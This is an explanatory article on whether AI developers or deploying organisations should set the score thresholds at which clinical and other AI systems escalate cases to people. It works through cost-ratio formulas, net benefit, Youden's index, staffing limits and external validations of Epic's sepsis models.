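# Who should set the threshold for escalating AI recommendations to humans: the developer or the deployer

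## What an escalation threshold does and who can change it

An escalation threshold is the score at which an AI system sends a case to a person. Hospitals use these thresholds to flag patients who may be getting worse, banks to flag payments that may be fraudulent, and police forces to flag possible face matches. The developer, which builds the system, usually supplies a default threshold. The deployer, which uses the system, may be able to change it, and it is often unclear which of them should have the final say.

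A typical example is the sepsis model that Epic, a US company that makes electronic health records, supplies to hospitals. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and the model gives every patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a higher risk, but it is not an absolute probability, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. Once the score passes a set threshold, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, and each health system then chooses its own.

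An alert creates work for staff. At Ochsner Health, a hospital group that ran an Epic sepsis model in 2022, an alert prompted a nurse to answer three questions: whether the symptoms suggested infection, whether at least two listed signs were present, and whether the patient had organ dysfunction that no chronic condition explained. Three yes answers prompted the nurse to start a protocol with a lactate blood test, closer monitoring and a timer visible to the whole team. Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues (2023), in *Alert to Action*, report that staff at 14 sites began 1,959 of these screenings in six months, and 237 ended with three yes answers. In 182 of those 237, the patient was already receiving appropriate care, and 39 led to the protocol. The time staff spend on flagged cases is the alert burden, and a hospital bears it whether or not the patient turns out to be ill.

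### Two reasons for passing a case to a person

The sepsis alert appears because a patient's risk looks high. Other systems pass a case on because the software's answer has low confidence, which researchers call selective prediction. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) explains that the model gives each prediction a confidence score and withholds those that score below a threshold. *READY or Not* (2026) describes the resulting tradeoff, in which a system that answers more cases itself tends to make more errors among them. Both works trace the theory to C. K. Chow, who worked out the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases decades before current AI.

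Lowering a risk threshold sends more cases to a hospital's staff, while lowering a confidence threshold sends fewer. What happens to the cases that are not escalated probably matters more. A patient who scores below the sepsis threshold still has doctors and nurses, who may spot the sepsis without the system's help. When a system does not escalate a case because its confidence is high, its answer stands, and there may be nobody to catch a mistake later.

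Some designs use both reasons at once. One way is to set two thresholds on a single score, so that the software decides the cases at either end and a person decides those in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) studies where to place the two thresholds. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a version for mammograms, in which the software used two thresholds to separate the images it could confidently class as normal from the rest. A radiologist then read both the suspicious and the uncertain images without being told how the software had classified them.

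The right confidence threshold also depends on who reviews the escalated cases, because handing over an uncertain case helps only if the human does better on it than the machine. Some methods, called "learning to defer", train the system to account for this, but *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* points out that they assume the human expert's accuracy is known. A developer is unlikely to know how accurate the staff are at a hospital that hasn't bought the system yet.

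### The figures that move with the threshold, and those that do not

Take 1,000 invented patients, of whom 100 have a disease. A system gives each of them one of four scores.

| Score | Patients | With the disease | Without it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 50 | 120 | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| 30 | 200 | 18 | 182 | 9% |
| 10 | 600 | 12 | 588 | 2% |

Suppose the hospital sets the threshold at 70. The system flags 80 patients, and 40 of them are true cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 40 of 100. Specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag, here 860 of 900. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 40 of 80. Now suppose the hospital lowers the threshold to 50.

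| | Threshold at 70 | Threshold at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 80 | 200 |
| True cases missed | 60 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 70% |
| Specificity | 96% | 86% |
| PPV | 50% | 35% |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The AUROC in the last row stays the same when the threshold moves. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order in which the system ranks people, so it doesn't show where the threshold is set. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give an example from a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities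 were divided by 100, the AUROC would not change, but doctors following the model would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUROC value is high enough on its own to show that a model is useful.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is also a property of the scores, so changing the threshold does not change it. But it affects what a threshold means. If the invented scores were percentages, they would be badly calibrated, since only half of the patients at 70 have the disease and only a quarter of those at 50. A hospital that set the threshold at 50 in order to act at a 50% risk would be acting on patients with a 25% risk.

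Moving the threshold from 70 to 50 finds 30 more sick patients and adds 90 false alarms. The figures in the two tables are not enough to decide whether that is a good exchange.

Changing the threshold can affect a real system more than it did the invented one. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, tested different thresholds on an AI system that reads chest X-rays at a university hospital in Munich. For fluid around the lungs in outpatients, the developer's default caught 46.8% of cases with a specificity of 98.0%. A much lower threshold caught 87.2%, but specificity fell to 69.3% and the share of outpatient X-rays that set off an alert rose from 10.6% to 44.0%. For lung nodules in inpatients, a higher threshold removed false alarms without reducing sensitivity in the sample. The default was therefore too high for fluid in outpatients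 and too low for nodules in inpatients.

### The parties

The developer knows how the system works inside, what data went into it and, if customers report back, how well it performs at many sites. The deployer connects the system to its own records and routines and decides what happens after an alert.

Staff who receive the escalated cases have to deal with the alerts, and they can undo a threshold in practice by ignoring them. They can also get the threshold changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The people the scores describe, such as patients or account holders, bear the consequences of both kinds of error. They seldom know that a threshold exists, though Van Calster and colleagues list patient preference among the factors that may change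 how much weight each error should get.

The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews many medical AI products before sale. In its order on the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a rival sepsis product from Prenosis, the FDA (2024) notes that too high a risk category can lead to unnecessary treatment and too low a category can delay treatment that the patient needs. The order requires the maker to test the product on representative patients, give clinical reasons for its performance goals, monitor results in real use and tell users how the product is currently performing. It does not specify numerically how much worse a delay is than an unnecessary treatment.

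### Fixed, adjustable within a range, or free

In some products the developer fixes the threshold. Rudolph and colleagues write that developers or vendors typically set the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity in advance, and that users may be unable to adjust it for their own patients. Preset thresholds also make products hard to compare. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, ran two commercial tools at their manufacturers' default settings on 1,707 X-rays. One had higher sensitivity for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, and the other had higher specificity for all three. Two equally good systems with different thresholds could produce that pattern.

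Even with a fixed system, the deployer can sometimes decide when to alert staff. The Sepsis ImmunoScore sorts patients into four risk categories. Ochsner's Epic model also sorted patients into four, and the hospital group chose to interrupt staff only for the top two. When the developer sets the boundaries between categories and the deployer chooses which categories a nurse is called for, each sets part of the threshold.

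Other products come with a range of settings. The clearance papers that the FDA (2025) published for Annalise Enterprise, which moves urgent chest X-rays up a radiologist's list, give five operating points for a collapsed lung. From the lowest to the highest, sensitivity falls from 97.1% to 90.7% and specificity rises from 88.2% to 96.7%. A single AUC of 0.984 covers all five. The papers do not state who picks the operating point. For cmTriage, which flags suspicious mammograms, the clearance summary from the FDA (2019) gives a default sensitivity of 93%. In a population where 0.5% of women have cancer, that default would flag 24% of exams, almost four times the 6.4% it would flag with the sensitivity set to 84.4%.

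In the most flexible arrangement, the deployer can choose any threshold, as Epic's customers can. With the older Epic sepsis model, two county emergency departments used the recommended alert score of 6, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, while a hospital in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* used 10. Other systems have no numerical threshold. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language-model assistant at Penda Health's clinics that shows red alerts for serious problems and yellow alerts for lesser concerns. Penda set the threshold mainly by rewording the model's instructions. Early versions raised too many red alerts over gaps in the recorded medical history. Penda made that rule more lenient because acting on every alert would have changed the clinics' record-keeping too drastically.

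A default threshold is only as good as the reasoning behind it, regardless of who can change it, and some defaults are set without any. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports an example from its own system for predicting deterioration in hospital patients. The software had a threshold of 0.72 with no basis, which caught 4.3% of the time windows it should have flagged. A threshold of 0.153, derived from the data, caught 35.2%.

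### What a good threshold depends on

An escalation threshold depends on how the system performs at the site, how bad each kind of error is, and how many staff are there to respond.

Performance varies too much between sites for a single default threshold to suit them all. When Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's current model at four US health systems, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one and 37 at another. Equipment alone can have a similar effect. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the best threshold for one breast-screening system was 16, 30 or 37, depending on the X-ray machine's manufacturer. Setting a separate threshold for each manufacturer cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the system found slightly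 more cancers. The deployer holds the records that reveal such differences, but the developer may be the only party with the skill or model access to explain them.

How much weight to give each error is a value judgement, and Van Calster and colleagues insist that it should be made on medical grounds, not by a statistical formula. Experts disagree widely about it. In discussions of the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from a 5% to a 40% risk of malignancy. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, while 40% means accepting up to three for every two. Neither the developer nor the hospital's managers have special knowledge here that the clinicians lack, and the patient may weigh the errors differently from all of them. The choice of threshold is even less settled for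 systems that remove cases from human view. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, call it "presently unclear" how to determine the threshold below which no radiologist reads a mammogram.

Staffing is the most local input to the threshold. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* reports on an emergency-department alert for patients who might join a treatment trial. Few people were available to follow up the alerts, so the team chose a threshold that kept false alarms down. They accepted that the model would miss some patients and used simpler rules, such as a recent dose of naloxone, to catch some of them. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme whose data scientists give the clinical team a table showing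 the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds. The clinicians then choose a threshold with a workload they can handle. A developer who fixes the threshold in advance has to guess at the staffing of wards it has never seen. A hospital that sets its own needs a local test to estimate how many patients it will miss.

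## Working out a threshold from the costs of error and the staff available

In the invented example of 1,000 patients, lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 found 30 more sick patients and added 90 false alarms, or three for each extra patient found. The change is worth making if missing a sick patient is more than three times as bad as raising a false alarm. Before a hospital can use test results to set a threshold, it needs to decide how many times worse a missed patient is than a false alarm, which is called the cost ratio.

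### The threshold for flagging a high risk

Suppose a patient has probability p of having the disease. If the hospital flags the patient, there is a 1 − p chance that the flag is a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. If it does not flag the patient, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

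p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates the second case with a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and so should offer a biopsy when the risk is above 10%.

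The harm of a miss should be measured as the extra harm compared with finding the disease, since patients whose disease is found may still suffer. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) estimate that severe illness or death follows 95% of missed ovarian cancers, 15% of those that doctors find, and 5% of operations on tumours that turn out to be benign. Finding a cancer therefore lowers the risk of severe illness or death by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. A more cautious person might accept many more unnecessary operations and choose 1%.

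### The threshold for handing over an uncertain answer

Now let q be the probability that the software's answer is right. If the answer stands, the expected cost is (1 − q) × E, where E is the cost of an error. If a person reviews the case, the cost is R, whether or not the software was right. Assuming that the reviewer always gets it right, a review is cheaper when

q < 1 − R/E.

If an error costs as much as four reviews, a person should see every case in which the software's confidence is below 75%.

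This is a form of Chow's rule. For a yes-or-no question, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as handing the case to a person whenever the probability of "yes" is between c and 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If c is 0.25, a person reviews cases where that probability is between 25% and 75%. As the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes, a review has to cost less than half as much as an error, because otherwise deciding by coin toss would cost no more on average than a review.

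The two formulas can give different thresholds for what looks like the same cost ratio. Suppose a miss costs four times as much as a nurse's review. The first formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Under the second, the nurse reviews every patient whose chance of being well is below 75%, which means a risk above 25%. They differ because the first formula, used this way, includes the cost of the review only when the alarm is false, while the second includes it for every escalated case. The two agree once the hospital subtracts the cost of the review from the benefit of finding a sick patient. That leaves a net benefit of three times the cost of a review, and 1/(1 + 3) is 25%. The gap is small when misses are very costly. At a ratio of 19, the thresholds are 5% and 5.3%.

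The phrase "times as bad" can mislead if the comparison isn't specified. *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts a correct automatic answer as a gain of 1, a review as 0 and an error as a loss of k, which gives a threshold of k/(k + 1). On this scale, an error whose loss is three times the gain from a correct answer gives a threshold of 75%, the same as an error that is as bad as four reviews. If a hospital tells a developer that an error is "four times as bad", the right threshold could be 75% if the hospital is comparing the error with a review, or 80% if it is comparing the error with the gain from a correct answer.

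Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they are right with probability h, the confidence threshold falls to h − R/E, so reviewers who are right 90% of the time would lower it from 75% to 65%. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) tested a system that estimates each reviewer's chance of error as well as the software's. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts who had limited time, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

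### Net benefit and decision curves

Once a hospital has a cost ratio, it can compare thresholds by their net benefit. This is the number of true cases flagged, minus the number of false alarms after converting them into the same unit. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, nine false alarms cancel out one true case. Written as a formula, with t as the threshold probability,

net benefit = (true cases flagged − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients.

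Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, with the cost ratio as the exchange rate. The table shows the net benefit for the 1,000 invented patients, multiplied by 1,000 to express it as a number of true cases.

| Patients flagged | Miss 19 times as bad (t = 5%) | Miss 9 times as bad (t = 10%) | Miss 1.5 times as bad (t = 40%) |
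|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 70 | 38 | 36 | 13 |
| Score of 50 or more | 63 | 56 | −17 |
| Score of 30 or more | 72 | 53 | −120 |
| Everyone | 53 | 0 | −500 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best threshold is 30 in the first column, 50 in the second and 70 in the third, though the system and the patients are the same in all three. The first and last columns differ as much as the clinicians did in their thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery, which ranged from 5% to 40%.

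A decision curve is a graph of net benefit across a range of threshold probabilities, with lines for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. In the prostate example that Vickers and colleagues use, following the model beats giving everyone a biopsy unless the doctor's threshold is below about 2 or 3%. They end the graph at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before a biopsy. Once doctors have decided which thresholds are reasonable, a decision curve can show whether a system is worth using, but it can't be used to choose the threshold. Vickers and colleagues call the belief that it can a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". A developer could therefore publish a decision curve without knowing any customer's cost ratio, although the curve would be different at a hospital where the disease was more or less common.

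### The value judgement in Youden's index

Researchers often avoid the cost ratio by choosing the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In the invented example, the index is 0.36 at a threshold of 70, 0.56 at 50 and 0.53 at 30, so the best threshold by this measure is 50. These figures match the middle column of the table, divided by 100, because the index gives equal weight to the share of sick patients flagged and the share of healthy patients not flagged. With 100 sick patients and 900 healthy ones, missing one sick patient lowers the index as much as nine false alarms do.

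Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, discuss the general result that maximising Youden's index amounts to setting the threshold probability equal to the share of people who have the disease. The index therefore implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm if 1% have the disease, but only equally bad if half do. Yet a missed cancer does not do more harm to a patient because the cancer is rare. Rousson and Zumbrunn show the effect with data on 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. Maximising Youden's index gave a threshold of about 31%. For a clinician whose own threshold was much different, using that one was worse than treating everyone or treating nobody.

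Choosing the threshold that produces the fewest total errors is no more neutral. Wynants and colleagues point out that this choice assumes a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine.

### When there are too few staff

A hypothetical hospital considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so it sets its threshold at a 5% risk. The system then flags 120 patients a day, but the staff can see only 50.

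| Risk | Patients a day | True cases a day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 50 | 10 |
| 7% to 10% | 25 | 2 |
| 5% to 7% | 45 | 2.7 |

If the hospital leaves the threshold at 5% and staff see whichever 50 patients they get to, they will find about six true cases a day. Raising the threshold to 10% lets them find ten. But 10% is right for a hospital that considers a miss only 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and this hospital's doctors still consider a miss worse than that. At 10%, nearly five sick patients whom the hospital would have wanted to flag go unflagged every day.

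Enough extra staff to see another 25 patients a day would find two more true cases but also handle 23 false alarms. Since finding a true case is worth 19 false alarms, the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 15 false alarms. Staff for the remaining 45 patients would find 2.7 more cases, but the net gain would be equivalent to avoiding only 9. Staff for a 121st patient would bring no gain, because below a 5% risk the false alarms outweigh the cases found. The hospital should write down both the 5% threshold it wants and the 10% threshold it can staff, because otherwise nobody may think to lower the threshold when new staff arrive.

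Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, simulated a real choice of this kind at Stanford Hospital. A model identified patients at high risk of dying within a year so that doctors could talk with them about the care they wanted. With enough staff time for one conversation a day, the hospital would achieve just under half of the possible benefit. With enough for five, it would achieve nearly all of it, because four or more patients seldom needed the conversation on the same day. Following up with patients after they left hospital, even if it worked only half the time, would help more than adding one conversation a day on the ward. A hospital with too few staff may therefore have better options than raising the threshold.

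Shortages can also change the threshold for some resources and not others. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) calculate the net benefit that remains under a limit such as three free intensive care beds. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit. A false alarm is worse when it uses up a converted bed, so those beds need a higher threshold.

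Staff workload can change within hours. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a confidence threshold that changes with it. The paper assumes that a language model either answers a question itself or passes it to experts who are always right. Its formula replaces the cost of one review with the full cost of adding a case to the queue, including the delay to later cases. Suppose again that an error costs four reviews. With no cases waiting, the threshold is 75%. If the delay costs as much as one more review, the threshold falls to 50%. In a test on medical exam questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when the experts dealt with each question before the next arrived, but it helped once they fell behind. A developer can supply this rule, but applying it requires the length of the queue, which only the deployer can provide.

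### A threshold based on tolerable workload

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, started from the number of alarms that staff could handle. They studied VC-MAES, a system that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. Several team members, including Jang, work for its developer, AITRICS. The data came from 48,790 admissions to a 708-bed hospital in South Korea. Based on earlier studies, the team aimed for 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days, counting no more than one alarm per patient per day. They compared the resulting threshold with those from standard statistical methods, including the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against positive predictive value (PPV).

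| Method | Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | Alarms per 100 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 15 | 78% | 1.2% | 19.2 |
| Tolerable workload | 29 | 59% | 2.9% | 6.4 |
| F1 score | 60 | 19% | 13.6% | 0.7 |

The workload method cut alarms by two thirds compared with Youden's index, but it missed more events and shortened the average warning time from 255 minutes to 219. Because events made up only about 0.24% of the readings, using Youden's index meant treating a miss as about 400 times as bad as a false alarm. Based on the published sensitivity and specificity, raising the threshold from 15 to 29 removed about 230 false-positive readings for every true positive it lost. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which the study did not specify.

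Every threshold from 23 to 39 met the workload target, so the team still had to choose among them. Sensitivity fell from 67% at 23 to 44% at 39, and the team chose 29, near the middle of the range. A ward that could handle ten alarms per 100 patient-days could use 23 and catch two thirds of the events. The study did not test whether patients did better with the new threshold. It is good evidence that Youden's index can produce more alarms than a ward can handle, but weaker evidence that 29 is the right threshold, even for that hospital.

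### When a score is not a probability

Both formulas give a threshold as a probability, but many scores, like those of the invented patients, are not probabilities. For a hospital using VC-MAES that wanted to act at a 5% risk, a threshold of 5 would be far too low, because even at a threshold of 15 only 1.2% of the flagged readings came before an event. The score that corresponds to a 5% risk must be above 29, because the average risk among readings of 29 or higher was only 2.9%.

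A system's confidence scores can be just as misleading. Sayin and colleagues tested several models that sorted product reviews into positive, negative and neutral, and passed reviews below a confidence threshold to a person. For reviews of electronics, the most accurate model was right 81% of the time. But when an error lost eight times as much value as a correct answer gained, using that model was worse than sending every review to a person, because it was often wrong when its confidence was high. A simpler model with 76% accuracy was slightly better than sending everything to a person. Recalibration, which adjusts confidence scores to match observed results, removed almost all the cases where using a model was worse than sending everything to a person.

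The probabilities need to be accurate mainly around the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* gives the example of an 80% threshold, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. A developer that doesn't know which threshold a hospital will use cannot tell where accuracy matters most. If the probabilities are unreliable, the hospital can instead use its own past cases to count the misses and false alarms at each possible threshold, then choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. This method still requires a cost ratio, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* recommends a version of it when confidence scores are only estimates.

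### What the developer and the deployer can each know

| Input | Who can know it |
|---|---|
| How well the system ranks cases, and its sensitivity and specificity at earlier sites | Developer |
| What each score meant as a probability in the development data | Developer |
| How common the condition is at the site, and what each score means there | Deployer, from its own records |
| What staff do after an alert, and how long it takes | Deployer |
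| How often the reviewers are right | Deployer |
| How many cases staff can see, and how many are waiting | Deployer |
| How much harm a miss does | Both in part: the developer can collect medical studies, but the deployer knows what else might catch the case |

The table omits the cost ratio because it is partly a value judgement, and whose judgement should count is a separate question. The ratio also depends on what happens after the alert. Wynants and colleagues note that surgery would normally require a higher risk threshold than a scan, and that a false alarm does more harm where waiting lists are long, because it delays someone else's treatment. They conclude that the threshold is not part of the model. A developer that still ships a default can state the cost ratio and workload it assumed, so that the deployer can check them against its own.

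## Checking the developer's default against local cases: the Epic sepsis models

A hospital can check a default threshold by running the system on its own patients and comparing the alerts with their outcomes. The test is called an external validation if the system was built without that hospital's records. Researchers have tested Epic's two sepsis models at more than two dozen US hospitals. Some found that the model they tested ranked patients' risk badly, which changing the threshold can't fix. Others found that it ranked risk fairly well, but that the score needed to catch a given share of cases was far from Epic's suggested starting point.

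### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, a formula that weights each fact about a patient, such as a vital sign or laboratory result, and adds up the weights. Epic built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

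In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital, with the alert threshold set at 6. Its AUROC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It still flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

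Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported Epic's objection that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. Epic added that "each health system needs to set thresholds" for each type of user, balancing missed cases against false alarms.

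Epic had a point about the different users. A false alarm is less disruptive for a rapid response team, whose job is to check on patients who may be getting worse, than for a nurse with a full ward. But Jercich notes that 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A different threshold would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63. Raising the threshold would have left more cases undetected than the 67% missed at 6, and lowering it would have flagged more than the 18% of hospitalisations flagged at 6.

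To estimate roughly how much the low AUROC matters, suppose that the scores of patients with and without sepsis form two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that caught a third of the cases at Michigan would then flag 18% of the patients without sepsis, close to the 17% the researchers observed. The table applies the same assumption to a hospital that wants to catch 80% of cases.

| AUROC | Share of patients without sepsis flagged when the system catches 80% of cases |
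|---|---|
| 0.63 (Michigan's result) | 65% |
| 0.76 (low end of Epic's range) | 44% |
| 0.83 (high end of Epic's range) | 31% |

At Michigan, alerts at a threshold of 6 produced about seven false alarms for each sepsis case they caught. The alerts were therefore the best option only in a narrow range, when a miss was between about 7 and 17 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss was less serious than that, it would have been better to have no alerts, and if it was more serious, to evaluate every patient.

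Even this may be generous, because doctors had already recognised many of the cases. Epic pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The Michigan researchers used the same figure as a criticism, since 183 is 7% of the sepsis cases. The model flagged 38 patients for each of those 183.

### Why Epic and Michigan measured different AUROCs

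Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic took its cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis.

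Wong and colleagues, who later tested version 2, suggest that version 1 may also have performed poorly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders can rank patients well without giving the doctor any new information.

Choosing a threshold requires first defining what counts as a case of sepsis and when it begins. Epic chose the definition for version 1 of its model. A hospital that uses a different definition can test the same threshold on the same patients and get a different sensitivity.

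### Version 1 at other hospitals

Michigan's result was not unusual. A 2023 study compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists their AUROCs, which ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. By the same rough calculation, catching 80% of cases would mean flagging about 76% of the patients without sepsis at the hospital with the lowest AUROC and 51% at the one with the highest.

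The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers think this is because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very sick.

In 2023, two county emergency departments in Houston used the alerts at Epic's recommended threshold of 6. The alerts interrupted physicians and nurses, although Epic had said two years earlier that a higher threshold would be appropriate for those groups. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 visits, or 4.9%, compared with 18% of hospitalisations at Michigan. Much of that gap may come from differences between the patients, since many emergency department patients go home the same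 day. But a hospital that planned its staffing around Michigan's alert rate would have expected more than three times as many alerts as it received.

The Houston alerts caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a PPV of 7.6%, when the researchers counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert. When they counted sepsis at any time during the visit or hospital stay, sensitivity rose to about 42% and the PPV to 31.4%. A vendor and a critic could therefore quote very different but accurate figures for the same threshold.

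The alerts also came late. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the median warning time was zero, and half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. Raising the threshold could not have helped, because a patient's score never passes a higher threshold before a lower one. The alerts were live throughout the study and may have prompted some of the blood cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which could have made the model look better than it was.

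Patel and colleagues combined the published AUROCs of several Epic tools, drawing on 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients. Version 1 of the sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), well below Epic's range, but that estimate comes from only the nine networked hospitals and two studies at Michigan. Epic's index for predicting when hospital patients will deteriorate nearly matched the result from Epic's own sites, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.80. The index that predicts death within a year or so had a pooled AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.89 from Epic's sites.

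The end-of-life index also shows how much a fixed threshold's performance depends on the patients. At a threshold of 45, it caught 63% of deaths among people with metastatic cancer at Stanford, with a specificity of 70%. Among adults aged 65 or older in the south-eastern US, the same threshold caught 23%, with a specificity of 98%. Patel and colleagues suggest that each trade-off might suit its own population, since a clinic for people with advanced cancer may care more about missing someone. But a clinic could not have known from the number 45 alone which trade-off it would get.

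### A trial in which version 1 alerts helped patients

The best evidence in favour of version 1 comes from MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) reports that the hospital prepared by forming a committee of emergency doctors, pharmacists, infection specialists and data experts, and by running the model for nine months without showing anyone the scores. At a proposed threshold of 5, the model flagged 1,644 emergency visits and averaged fewer than 12 alerts a day.

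Among patients with a suspected infection, that threshold caught 89.5% of those who later died or spent at least three days in intensive care, with a PPV of 27%. These figures are much better than Michigan's, but the comparison is unfair because MetroHealth looked only at emergency patients with a suspected infection and counted only severe outcomes. The silent alert came before antibiotics 53.6% of the time, which may have been the most important finding for the hospital's plans, because a visible alert might have sped up treatment in those cases.

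MetroHealth then ran a randomised trial from August to December 2019. When a patient's score triggered an alert, the last digit of their identification number determined whether staff saw it. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 598 patients.

| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) |
|---|---|---|
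| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

The share of patients who received antibiotics did not differ between the groups, so the faster treatment did not come from giving antibiotics to more people. A smaller share of patients died within 28 days with the alert (6.0% versus 9.9%), but a difference of that size could have arisen by chance in a trial this small.

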